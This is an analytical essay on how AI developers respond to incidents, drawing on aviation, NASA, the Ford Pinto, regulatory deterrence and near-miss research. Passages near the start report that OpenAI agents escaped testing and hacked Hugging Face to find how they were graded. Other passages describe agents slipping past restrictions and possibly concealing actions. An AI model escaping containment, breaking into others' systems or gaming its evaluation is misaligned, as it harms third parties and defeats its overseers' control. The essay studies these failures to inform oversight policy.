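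The comparison with nuclear weapons is less encouraging than it sounds, because governments that understand a technology's danger may race to build it instead of restraining it. The governments that first understood what an atomic bomb could do tried to build one, and serious talks on controlling it began only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

The best recent example of a warning shot came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped and hundreds of them hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how their test was being graded. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new, yet the mood among people working on AI policy seemed to change. Sinha (2026) observes in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety had taken over public debate about AI by September. The other trigger, besides the hack, was the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher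 who warned that AI could kill everyone within the decade.

However, Sinha counts at least one surge of this kind every year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments. The surges may be building on one another, as optimists predict, or each may fade with little lasting effect. The two possibilities look the same in headlines until companies or governments change what they do.

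The idea of a warning shot can also become circular. If people use the term only for events that changed minds, warning shots will always seem to work, because ignored incidents aren't counted. This problem resembles the hindsight objection to normalisation of deviance, so both views need evidence from incidents that were not selected for their consequences.

### Misbehaviour as an engineering problem

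The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan proposed treating AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that argued against the habit of seeing AI as a separate species. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) applies this view to the Hugging Face hack and similar events. Kapoor and Narayanan think developers can deal with such incidents without first making AI systems share human goals.

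Many AI safety researchers see the incidents as a crisis of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Many security specialists see them as the result of companies neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the security specialists that these are mainly security failures, and say that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face hack. But they think that as agents become more capable, developers will also need new research, practical tools, and organisational changes to ensure that staff use those tools.

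This optimistic view depends on timing. The agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did. The public reacted fiercely even though the harm was relatively small. If capabilities and dangers continue to grow gradually, developers should have several chances to correct themselves before a failure becomes catastrophic. But gradual growth is not guaranteed, and agents that learn to conceal their actions would give less warning.

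Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. The first admission counts against the view that visible failures bring correction. If known methods would have stopped the hack, OpenAI already knew what to do and needed a stronger reason to do it. Despite their optimism, Kapoor and Narayanan accordingly want companies to be liable for what their agents do and to face standards for how they organise safety work.

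### Whether AI companies' disclosures work like aviation reports

*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) recounts a series of incidents that AI companies disclosed in the second half of 2026. These disclosures are somewhat like pilots' reports to NASA. But non-punitive reporting depends on someone independent to read the reports and someone with the power to compel a fix. In aviation, NASA reads the reports and the FAA has that power.

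A mechanic can write to NASA without asking the airline, whereas an AI company decides which of its incidents to publish. A closer parallel is the FAA schemes that let firms avoid a penalty by disclosing their own violations and following the agency's process. Even there, firms report to an authority that can act against them if they do not fix the problem.

OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face hack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They studied events between 26 June and 13 July, and stated that, apart from what they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI published its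 own findings the same day, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed to matters the company had still not disclosed.

This was real scrutiny, and the investigators could tell readers about the redactions, but the investigation depended on OpenAI's agreement. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. METR itself has called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by agents from major developers and wants investigators to be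 able to run the models and analyse their training data.

Nobody in this arrangement could order OpenAI to change anything. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes giving a government agency both of the powers that aviation relies on. The agency could demand the information it needed to find an incident's cause, then require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. But the proposal covers only publicly released systems, so it would have missed the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face hack. This is a serious gap if much of the misbehaviour happens during testing.

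Aviation's rules would also have ruled out leniency in this case. The FAA excludes accidents and crimes from its waiver, and an agent breaking into another company's servers is closer to an accident, and perhaps a crime, than to a pilot drifting off course and reporting it. The pilot is a better comparison for an agent that slips past a restriction inside a sealed test. AI companies' disclosures therefore meet the first of aviation's conditions only when a company invites outsiders in, and do not by themselves meet the second. New incident-reporting laws could change that.

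Defenders of voluntary disclosure can reasonably reply that aviation does not fully meet these conditions either, since NASA analyses only some of its reports and the FAA does not act on every alert. Publication may also provide some of the scrutiny a regulator would, because customers, journalists, security experts and victims all read what a company admits. Even the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose company was the victim, wanted mandatory public reporting but stopped short of backing a bill that would let the government throttle or shut down an AI model, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. Most importantly, if fines deter companies from reporting, as Wei and Heim described, that would matter a great deal here, because outsiders have little chance of discovering what happens inside a company's tests.

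That last point is a good reason to protect companies that report promptly, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone what to fix. The FAA can waive a pilot's fine and still act on the hazard, and it can take an airline to court for abandoning an agreed repair. Customers and journalists can embarrass an AI company, but they usually can't check whether it has corrected the fault.

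## The view that competition and weak penalties set the standard

A developer still has to decide whether to pay for a repair that nobody outside the company can check. People who hold the third view expect the company to leave out any safeguard that costs more than it is likely to lose without it, especially if its rivals do the same.

On this view, firms lower their standards because doing so is profitable, and habit explains little. Staff may well get used to a fault, but they would stop tolerating it if it became expensive. This would also explain why a company that understands normalisation of deviance might still lower its standards, since understanding the problem does not make safeguards cheaper.

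### When it pays to leave a fault alone

Economists describe the decision with a model of deterrence that goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, apply it to factories. In their account, a plant breaks its pollution limit when it gains more by doing so than it expects to lose in penalties. A firm therefore complies only if

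*C* < *p* × *F*

where *C* is the cost of complying, *p* is the chance of a penalty and *F* is the size of the penalty.

Suppose a repair costs $100 million and the chance of a penalty for not making it is 20%. The penalty must then exceed $500 million to make the repair worthwhile. Even a $50 million penalty would not deter the firm, because it would expect to lose only $10 million by leaving the fault alone.

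Customers and courts can also make a fault expensive. With some invented figures for lost sales and lawsuits, the sum might look like this:

| Possible loss if the firm leaves the fault | Size | Chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's penalty | $50 million | 20% | $10 million |
| Lost sales | $150 million | 40% | $60 million |
| Damages in court | $200 million | 10% | $20 million |
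| Total | | | $90 million |

The firm still saves $10 million by doing nothing, but the penalty now needs to exceed only $100 million, instead of $500 million, to change its decision. A modest fine can therefore have a large effect when customers and courts already put most of the pressure on the firm, and very little otherwise.

Firms rarely know the chance of a penalty, so they estimate it from what the regulator has done before. Shimshack and Ward assume that a plant raises its estimate when it sees the regulator fine a neighbour, and may lower it when violations go unpunished. For example, a developer might start out as if it had seen five failures, one of which was penalised, which gives an estimate of 20%. After ten more failures without a penalty, its estimate would be 1 in 15, or about 7%. The penalty needed to justify a $100 million repair would rise from $500 million to $1.5 billion.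 If the next failure led to a fine, the estimate would rise to 2 in 16 and the necessary penalty would fall to $800 million.

Tolerance can lower standards on this view too, by changing the penalties firms expect to pay rather than what they regard as normal. If firms are weighing the odds of a penalty, they should change their conduct soon after those odds change, whereas a habit should take longer to break.

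The model also applies less well to very large accidents, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to cover the harm it might cause. If a developer with $20 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $200 billion in damage, the expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer expects to lose only $200 million. It would turn down a $500 million safeguard that removed the whole risk, even though the safeguard would cost much less than the expected harm.

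### How rivals pull each other down

Competition can lower standards even at a company whose leaders want to keep them high. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between strict testing, which delays a release, and loose testing. The table shows their profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B tests strictly | B tests loosely |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests strictly** | 60, 60 | 10, 80 |
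| **A tests loosely** | 80, 10 | 40, 40 |

If B is strict, A earns 80 by loosening its tests and only 60 by staying strict. If B is loose, A earns 40 by loosening and only 10 by staying strict. Whatever B does, A earns more by loosening, and the same is true for B. Both therefore loosen and earn 40 each, when they would have earned 60 each if both had stayed strict.

Now suppose A's leaders care about safety enough to give up $25 million a year for strict tests. If B is strict, strict testing is worth 85 to A and loose testing 80, so A stays strict. But if B loosens its tests, strict testing is worth 35 to A and loose testing 40. A then loosens its tests too, although nobody there has become careless or changed their mind about safety. Some safety frameworks have clauses that let a developer reconsider its safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without them.

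If both developers have these preferences, each will test strictly if it expects the other to, and loosely if it doesn't, so they could settle at either standard. Custom can then decide which one they settle at, even though both firms are weighing costs and benefits, so habit and incentives are harder to separate than the debate suggests. With these preferences, an expected penalty of just over $5 million for loose testing would make A test strictly whatever B did. If the firms cared only about profit, the expected penalty would have to be more than $30 million.

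*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes other ways competition weakens AI developers' reasons to invest in safety. Safety research costs money up front, and rivals can often use the results without paying for them. A serious accident would also damage the whole industry's reputation, so the developer responsible would bear only part of that loss.

However, competition sometimes raises standards. Carmakers advertise crash ratings because buyers care about surviving a crash. Trout expects the market to discipline firms better when a product harms its buyers than when it harms outsiders. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server harms someone who isn't a customer and so cannot punish the developer by switching to a rival.

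### The Ford Pinto and its memo

The Ford Pinto is probably the most famous example of a company supposedly calculating that safety did not pay. Ford began selling the small car in 1970, with a fuel tank behind the rear axle that could leak and catch fire in a rear-end collision. *Pinto Madness* (1977), an investigation in the magazine Mother Jones, alleged that Ford had waited eight years to make inexpensive improvements because a cost-benefit analysis had found them unprofitable.

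The sums came from an internal Ford memorandum, which the magazine reproduced in Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage Associated with the Static Rollover* (1977):

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
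| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The change would have cost almost three times the memo's estimate of the benefit. To many readers, this looked like proof that Ford had let people burn to save $11 a car.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor, disputed this reading in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). According to a summary on Overlawyered, a blog critical of American litigation, Schwartz showed that the memo was about rollovers in American cars generally, not rear-end collisions, and did not consider what Ford might have to pay in lawsuits. The printed sums support him. Their title refers to a rollover test, and they cover 12.5 million vehicles, when only about two million Pintos were on the road in 1977.

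The memo compared costs and benefits for society, using a value for a human life from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, so it was not a deterrence calculation. Ford wrote it in 1973 to argue against a rule NHTSA had proposed. By then the Pinto had been on sale for three years, so the memo cannot explain the original design. It does show that Ford used cost estimates to resist a stricter legal standard, as the third view would also predict.

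Schwartz also doubted that the Pinto was unusually dangerous overall. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a business ethics paper that draws on his work, reports 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos a year, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all cars. The Pinto's weakness was much narrower than its reputation suggests. In the rear-end fires at issue, its death rate was about 22% above that of other small cars in a rough comparison for 1975 to 1980. One rival, the Chevrolet Vega, passed rear-end fuel-system tests that the Pinto failed.

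In *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, Lee and Ermann (1999) went further and argued that nobody at Ford ever made a "decision" to market an unsafe car. From original documents and interviews with people involved, they described the Pinto as a routine result of separate departments doing their jobs within a wider network of companies and regulators. This sounds much more like Vaughan's account of NASA than like the story of a company trading lives for money.

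Dennis Gioia, who handled possible recalls at Ford, first saw a report about the Pinto in 1973. In The New Yorker's *The engineer's lament*, he describes having to judge when the evidence was strong enough to put a case on the agenda, and then to persuade executives to spend perhaps $30 million on a recall. Ford's reviewers considered the Pinto twice under their usual procedures and found no reason to act. The reviewers were following a routine, but the amount of evidence it required depended partly on the price of a recall.

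Cost pressure had also shaped the design. Richard Epstein, a law professor who wrote about Ford's later criminal trial, recounts the accusation that Ford rushed to sell a car weighing less than 2,000 pounds and costing less than $2,000. Such limits give engineers a reason to reject extra parts even if nobody weighs lives against dollars. Ford also had little to deviate from, because the federal fuel-system standard covered only frontal impacts when the Pinto went on sale, and American small cars commonly had the tank in the same place. Although the case is poor evidence that Ford coldly traded lives for money, it is quite good evidence that cost and industry practice can set the standard when the law does not.

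Later events suggest that outside pressure mattered. In 1974 NHTSA turned down a request to investigate the Pinto, but it opened an investigation in August 1977, just after the magazine article appeared. In February 1978 a California jury awarded a badly burned boy $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. That June, days before NHTSA was due to order a recall, Ford recalled 1.5 million cars, saying it wanted to end public concern. The possible criminal penalty was much smaller. When Indiana prosecuted Ford over the deaths of three teenagers in a Pinto, the maximum fine was $30,000, and the jury acquitted the company.

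### Evidence that enforcement changes conduct

A single case cannot show how firms generally respond to enforcement. Comparing many firms is also difficult, because regulators tend to inspect and fine the worst ones, which can make enforcement look useless or even harmful.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, avoided this problem by studying workplaces that California inspectors had picked at random. They compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the inspectors could have picked but did not. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs. He and his colleagues found no sign that the inspections hurt sales, employment or the firms' chances of survival.

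The random selection makes this unusually good evidence that inspections made workplaces safer, but why they did so is less clear. An inspector may frighten a manager with the prospect of a fine, or point out a hazard the manager had missed. In the second case, the result would support the optimistic view, that firms fix faults once they see them, as much as it would support the deterrence model.

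Shimshack and Ward compared fines with other kinds of enforcement at 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. They used the mills' monthly reports of how much of two common pollutants they had released into rivers and other waters. After a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds over the following year. Other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. Formal notices, orders and similar measures without a fine had no detectable effect. In the second year after a fine, the reduction appeared to shrink to about 27%, an estimate too uncertain to rule out no effect.

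Regulators imposed 24 fines, averaging $48,000, in a period when the mills recorded 423 violations. The fines came to about $2,700 per violation. If such small fines cut violations by two-thirds, then either compliance must have been cheap or mills feared more than the fine itself. Shimshack and Ward mention bad publicity and worse relations with the regulator as possibilities. They think a fine works mainly by convincing other mills that the regulator is serious. But the two-thirds estimate is based on only 24 fines and could easily be too high.

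Firms may also respond differently to enforcement. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why do Plants Comply?*, studied air pollution at 116 mills and found that enforcement increased compliance, but that pulp mills were less sensitive to inspections.

Publicity may have an even larger effect than fines. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing a press release whenever its penalties for a workplace exceeded $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA publicised only the larger penalty. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to isolate the effect of publicity. OSHA had not announced the rule, so firms had little chance to keep their penalties just below the cutoff.

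An OSHA press release led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within about three miles, and to fewer injuries. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much. This figure depends heavily on the method of calculation, since Johnson's 2017 draft, *Regulation by Shaming*, put it at 40 or more. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

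But bad publicity improved workplaces only in areas with strong unions, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), probably because it gave organised workers more leverage. This supports the third view against the idea that embarrassment is enough. AI developers get plenty of bad publicity, but its effect would depend on whether customers, staff or governments then do anything that costs the developers money.

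Together, these studies are strong evidence that many firms adjust their safety standards to what regulators do. The mills responded within a year to a fine on another firm, which is hard to explain if their standards were mainly habit. However, these regulators enforced clear rules, and the firms mostly knew how to comply. A paper mill can measure its discharge every month, but an AI developer may not know how often its agent will bypass a restriction or how to prevent this entirely. A fine can push the developer to take more precautions, but it can't guarantee that the misbehaviour stops.

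The deterrence model also depends on firms judging their risks reasonably well. NASA already had strong reasons not to lose a shuttle, and no fine could have added much to them. It launched Challenger because its managers misjudged the danger. Habit can therefore still matter, by distorting the risk estimates that firms use to make decisions.

### Whether penalties encourage concealment

One objection to heavier penalties is that firms will hide their failures. The safety record could then look better while safety got worse.

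Shimshack and Ward relied on the mills' own pollution reports, so they had to consider whether mills were hiding violations. If mills usually understated their pollution but told the truth when an inspector was present, reported violations should have risen during inspections. They did not rise significantly, even when the regulator had imposed a fine in the past year and mills had more reason to lie. Mills were also no more likely to skip a report after high emissions. These checks could have missed a mill that cleaned up quickly whenever an inspector arrived, but they showed no sign that fines had led mills to hide violations.

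The mills had strong reasons to report honestly, though. Reporting was compulsory, and employees who falsified a report could go to prison, whereas the company paid the fines for pollution. By contrast, Wei and Heim were discussing voluntary schemes when they warned that fines deter reporting. More worryingly, Trout mentions that critics of liability insurance have documented insurers encouraging clients to avoid liability by hiding information.

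The deterrence model also applies to concealment. Suppose a developer would pay $50 million for a failure it reported, and a regulator has a 10% chance of discovering a failure it hid. Hiding the failure will then be cheaper on average unless the penalty for hiding it exceeds $500 million. A regulator can make reporting the cheaper choice by punishing concealment more severely, by waiving much of the penalty for developers who report, or by making hidden failures easier to discover, for example by protecting employees who disclose them. A full waiver would remove the incentive to hide failures, but also much of the incentive to prevent them.

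### What regulators should do if this view is right

The remedy is to give independent people the power to stop a release if developers' standards slip because staff grow used to failures, or to make reporting safe if developers mainly lack information. Neither remedy changes the costs and benefits that a developer weighs when deciding how much to spend on safety, so people who think competition and weak penalties set the standard would expect both to fall short unless penalties are added.

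In the model, doubling the chance of a penalty deters as much as doubling its size. Better detection can therefore substitute for very large fines, which is useful where the law caps fines, as it does for car safety in the United States. The mill study also suggests that a regulator need not punish every firm, as long as the others notice when it punishes one. But a fine has to come soon enough to affect the next release, which may be only months away.

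The two-developer table supports rules that bind every competitor at once. A single strict developer loses business to its rivals, and if it eventually gives up, it will have done very little for safety. A common rule lets developers who already want high standards keep them without losing market share. The rule would have to cover foreign rivals as well, or domestic developers could complain of losing business to them.

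Fines are least useful against disasters that would bankrupt the developer, because it cannot lose more than it has. Trout proposes requiring the few leading developers to buy insurance against catastrophic risks, ideally from a mutual insurer they own together. The insurer could inspect its members and charge careless ones more, so they would pay for a risk before it caused an accident. Trout is affiliated with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in this idea, but he acknowledges its main weakness. Insurance also protects a developer from some of the cost of its own carelessness, and insurers in other industries have sometimes set their prices too low to win customers.

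## Evidence on whether escaping harm makes people accept more risk

The three views lead to different predictions about how much risk people take after a failure that hurts nobody. If tolerated failures become normal, people who escape harm should take more risk next time. If visible failures bring correction, they should take less, because they have learned about a danger without being harmed. If incentives set the standard, the escape should change little unless it changes the penalty people expect. Researchers have tested this in experiments with invented space missions and hurricanes, and have looked for the same patterns in airline records.

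### Near misses that look like successes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Some read that the manager's mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and some that it had avoided failure only by chance. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near-miss as after a success, and lower only after a failure. An organisation that judges its managers this way gives them little reason to examine near-misses.

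In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to choose between a safer and a riskier course of action. In one study, everyone saw the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option. Because only that paragraph differed, both groups faced the same stakes, and a difference in expected penalties cannot explain the result. This counts against the view that incentives explain everything.

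People who knew about the near misses felt safer, but did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from following rules. If so, a reviewer could quote the correct failure rate and still approve a launch they should have stopped.

It might seem reasonable to feel a little safer after hearing that something went well. But if a part has failed in 10 of 100 trials, one more safe trial lowers the observed failure rate only from 10% to 9.9%. A near miss can even be bad news. Suppose an engineer doesn't know whether a system is sturdy or fragile, and considers the two equally likely:

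| Result of one run | Sturdy system | Fragile system |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 0.1% | 1% |
| Near miss | 1% | 10% |
| Nothing unusual | 98.9% | 89% |

Before the first run, the engineer should put the chance of disaster at 0.55%. If nothing unusual happens, the estimate for the next run should fall to 0.53%. After a near miss, it should rise to 0.92%, because near misses are ten times as common in the fragile system. An engineer who counts the near miss as a success will lower the estimate instead.

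### Disasters avoided and disasters that almost happened

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that the effect of a near miss on later decisions depends on how people interpret it. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and made riskier decisions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions.

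If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents can conclude that the threat is serious or that it is nothing to worry about. In an article for PreventionWeb, a United Nations website about disaster risk, the researchers call the first kind of near miss "vulnerable" and the second "resilient". The optimistic and pessimistic views could therefore both be right, but about different near misses or different accounts of the same one. An AI developer's staff might hear that an agent "stayed inside the test network" or that it "was one wrong setting away from customers' data". Both could be true, but only the second is likely to worry them.

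Dillon-Merrill (2020) reports that people with different experiences of near misses judged the same costs and the same calculated risks differently. She concludes that the facts may not be enough to make people act, and that the story told alongside them matters too.

*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) studied decisions such as whether to evacuate or buy flood insurance, and found that people who had escaped harm before were less likely to protect themselves. According to *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011), this was true of professional risk experts as well as the general public.

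Much of this evidence comes from written scenarios, but Hurricane Dorian offers a check against a real near miss. In August 2019 forecasters expected it to hit Florida, but it never made landfall there. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, interviewed 871 residents of flood-prone areas while the storm approached and questioned 255 of them again several months later. Average worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4. Residents' concern about the consequences of a flood, estimates of its probability and expectations of damage did not change significantly.

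As in the laboratory, people felt safer without clearly changing their estimate of the odds. But the drop was small, and the researchers had no measurement from before the storm. Residents may have returned to their usual level of worry once the danger had passed, so the survey cannot show that the near miss left them more complacent than they were before it.

### Judging a decision by its result

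People also judge a past decision more kindly if it turned out well, which psychologists call outcome bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this in 1988 in an experiment with only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people recruited online in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), and published their plan before collecting the data.

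The participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Either the man or his doctor chose the operation, which then succeeded or failed. Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct):

| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Difference in standard deviations |
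|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The decision was equally good in every version because the decision-maker always had the same information. These differences are large by the usual conventions of psychology. They are also larger than in the original experiment, where each participant judged both successes and failures, and some remembered and repeated their earlier ratings. Even participants who said the result should not count showed a difference of 0.64 standard deviations.

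The evidence for outcome bias is strong when people judge the quality of a decision, but weaker when they judge its ethics. In *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat a study in which chance results had affected how ethical a decision seemed, but their main planned analysis did not confirm that effect.

An AI company might judge its last release the way the participants judged the operation. If the release caused no harm, the people who approved it will look wise and anyone who wanted a delay may look overcautious, which could make the next approval easier. However, the participants were judging someone else's past decision, not deciding whether to take a risk themselves. The experiment therefore shows that people approve of lucky decisions, but not that they then lower their standards.

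### Gradual and sudden misconduct

The idea that people overlook a slow decline more easily than a sudden one is central to normalisation of deviance. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported the most direct experimental test of this idea, but Max Bazerman no longer stands by the paper's claims.

In the first of its four studies, 76 people, mostly students, looked at pictures of a jar that held about $10 in pennies. They had to approve or reject someone else's estimates of the amount, and earned more if they approved high ones. For half of them, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the others, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same estimates, participants reportedly approved 52% of them after the gradual rise and 24% after the sudden jump.

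Bazerman later took part in a direct replication of one representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the original results. In a February 2025 statement on the Many Co-Authors page for *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, he wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". According to the same page, Francesca Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data. The 52% and 24% figures should therefore carry almost no weight. The idea that people are less likely to notice gradual decline has lost the experiment that seemed to support it best, though one failed replication does not prove that they notice it as easily as sudden decline.

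The experiments in *The Slippery Slope* (2015) examined people's own cheating rather than their tolerance of other people's. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, participants whose opportunities to cheat started small and grew gradually cheated at double the rate of those in the other conditions. This gives some support to the idea of gradual drift, but cheating for one's own gain is quite different from approving a product that seems slightly worse than the last one.

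### What airlines learned from near misses

Airlines provide a test with much higher stakes. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, analysed records of US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. The study covered 64 airlines, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016). The statistical method accounted for lasting differences between airlines, so an airline that was always safer than its rivals would not distort the result.

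Airlines became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not become safer after near misses without clear warnings of serious danger. These near misses included false alarms and faulty cockpit displays.

Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that airlines learned from near misses when these were of a recognised type that people knew had caused accidents before. An airline may therefore miss a new kind of danger until somebody gets hurt. Many errors could go unexamined this way. Madsen told Claims Journal that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights.

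The researchers cite Southwest Airlines Flight 1455, which ran off the end of a runway in Burbank, California, in March 2000. It went through a metal blast fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Steep, fast approaches had worked before, and the pilots made one here even though the runway was relatively short for a Boeing 737.

Near misses are not always easy to interpret, however. During one month, monitoring equipment at four airports recorded how often aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision. This happened 5 times in 16,433 encounters between aircraft at Memphis and 8 times in 148,883 at New York's Kennedy airport. The rate at Memphis was more than five times as high. Madsen and his colleagues, who compared Atlanta with Minneapolis, asked whether a higher rate means that an airport is more dangerous or that its staff are better at handling aircraft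 close together.

This is probably the near-miss study most relevant to companies, because it measured what organisations did over many years. It supports the optimistic view for failures that look dangerous and the pessimistic view for those that don't. But its evidence for the pessimistic view is limited. Airlines that fail to learn from a near miss do not necessarily become less safe. Accidents are also rare, so the analysis could have missed a small improvement.

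### Case studies that start with a disaster

Most research on normalisation of deviance itself does not use experiments or compare many firms. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) searched four databases for *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* and found 33 suitable papers about dangerous industries such as oil, rail and healthcare. Barkett and colleagues cited this review to support their argument about AI.

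Thirteen of the 33 papers are conceptual, meaning that they develop an idea and report no new data. Most of the others start from accidents or legal claims, such as the loss of the Ocean Ranger oil rig or a set of 34 malpractice claims. None of the 33 is a controlled experiment. Sedlar and colleagues did not grade the papers' quality with a formal tool, because such tools do not suit conceptual papers or case studies. They call their model preliminary.

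The hindsight objection therefore applies to most of the review, because studies that start with disasters can make tolerance look dangerous even when it makes no difference. If 900 of 1,000 chemical plants tolerate a known fault, and 1% of both tolerant and strict plants have a disaster, there will be nine disasters at tolerant plants and one at a strict plant. Investigators will find a tolerated fault in nine of the ten disasters, although tolerant plants were no more likely than strict ones to have a disaster. To discover this, they would also need to examine the 990 plants without one.

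Case studies can still show how people came to accept a fault, as Barkett and colleagues argue. But adding more disasters does not remove the selection bias, because researchers chose each new case in the same way.

Records from a whole programme are better evidence. Sedlar and colleagues describe a study of the anomalies NASA reported on its shuttle missions, which found that the number of reports fell before both the Challenger and Columbia disasters. The study's researchers thought NASA had probably stopped reporting familiar problems instead of solving them. This seems plausible, since damage to Challenger's booster seals had become more common, but a falling count on its own could also mean that engineers were fixing problems.

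Some of the 33 papers describe a cycle instead of a steady decline. In an account that the review attributes to Heimann, an organisation begins cautiously and has few accidents, then starts to see its precautions as wasteful and relaxes them until a major failure occurs. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) also describe firms moving between learning and forgetting after serious errors. If this is right, the optimistic and pessimistic views can both be true of the same firm at different times, and a burst of reforms soon after an incident is weak evidence of how long they will last.

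There is also evidence from workplaces that researchers chose for reasons other than a disaster. *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, based on interviews in hospitals, found that staff hesitated to raise problems that their colleagues regarded as normal. One interviewee described a clinician who at first found the hospital's rules for obtaining blood for transfusions oddly loose compared with those elsewhere. The interviewee said that people accepted the rules after a while.

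*A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking in Helicopter and Small Airplane* (Harris, Fein and Machin, 2022) reviewed research on why commercial pilots of small aircraft take risks, and found only ten suitable studies among 4,742 records. The most common risk was continuing to fly by sight into bad weather. The two main explanations were pressure to continue the flight and acceptance of risk, including normalisation of deviance. The review and the hospital interviews suggest that people get used to poor practice when no disaster follows, but they provide much less evidence that standards keep falling.

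### Whether the findings apply to AI developers

The laboratory tasks were short and mostly involved one person making a choice with little at stake. A decision to release an AI model takes much longer, involves many people and may be worth billions of dollars. Colleagues could correct one person's false sense of safety, or they could share it. Still, the near-miss effect appeared among NASA staff and risk professionals as well as students, so AI developers are probably susceptible too.

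The airline study suggests that developers are most likely to go wrong with incidents that do not look dangerous. If an agent breaks into another company's servers, the danger is obvious and its developer will probably investigate. If an agent works around a minor restriction and then finishes its task correctly, the result looks more like a success, and the developer might overlook the incident even if it resulted from the same tendency to treat restrictions as obstacles. AI is also new, so many of its failures will not yet belong to a category known to be dangerous.

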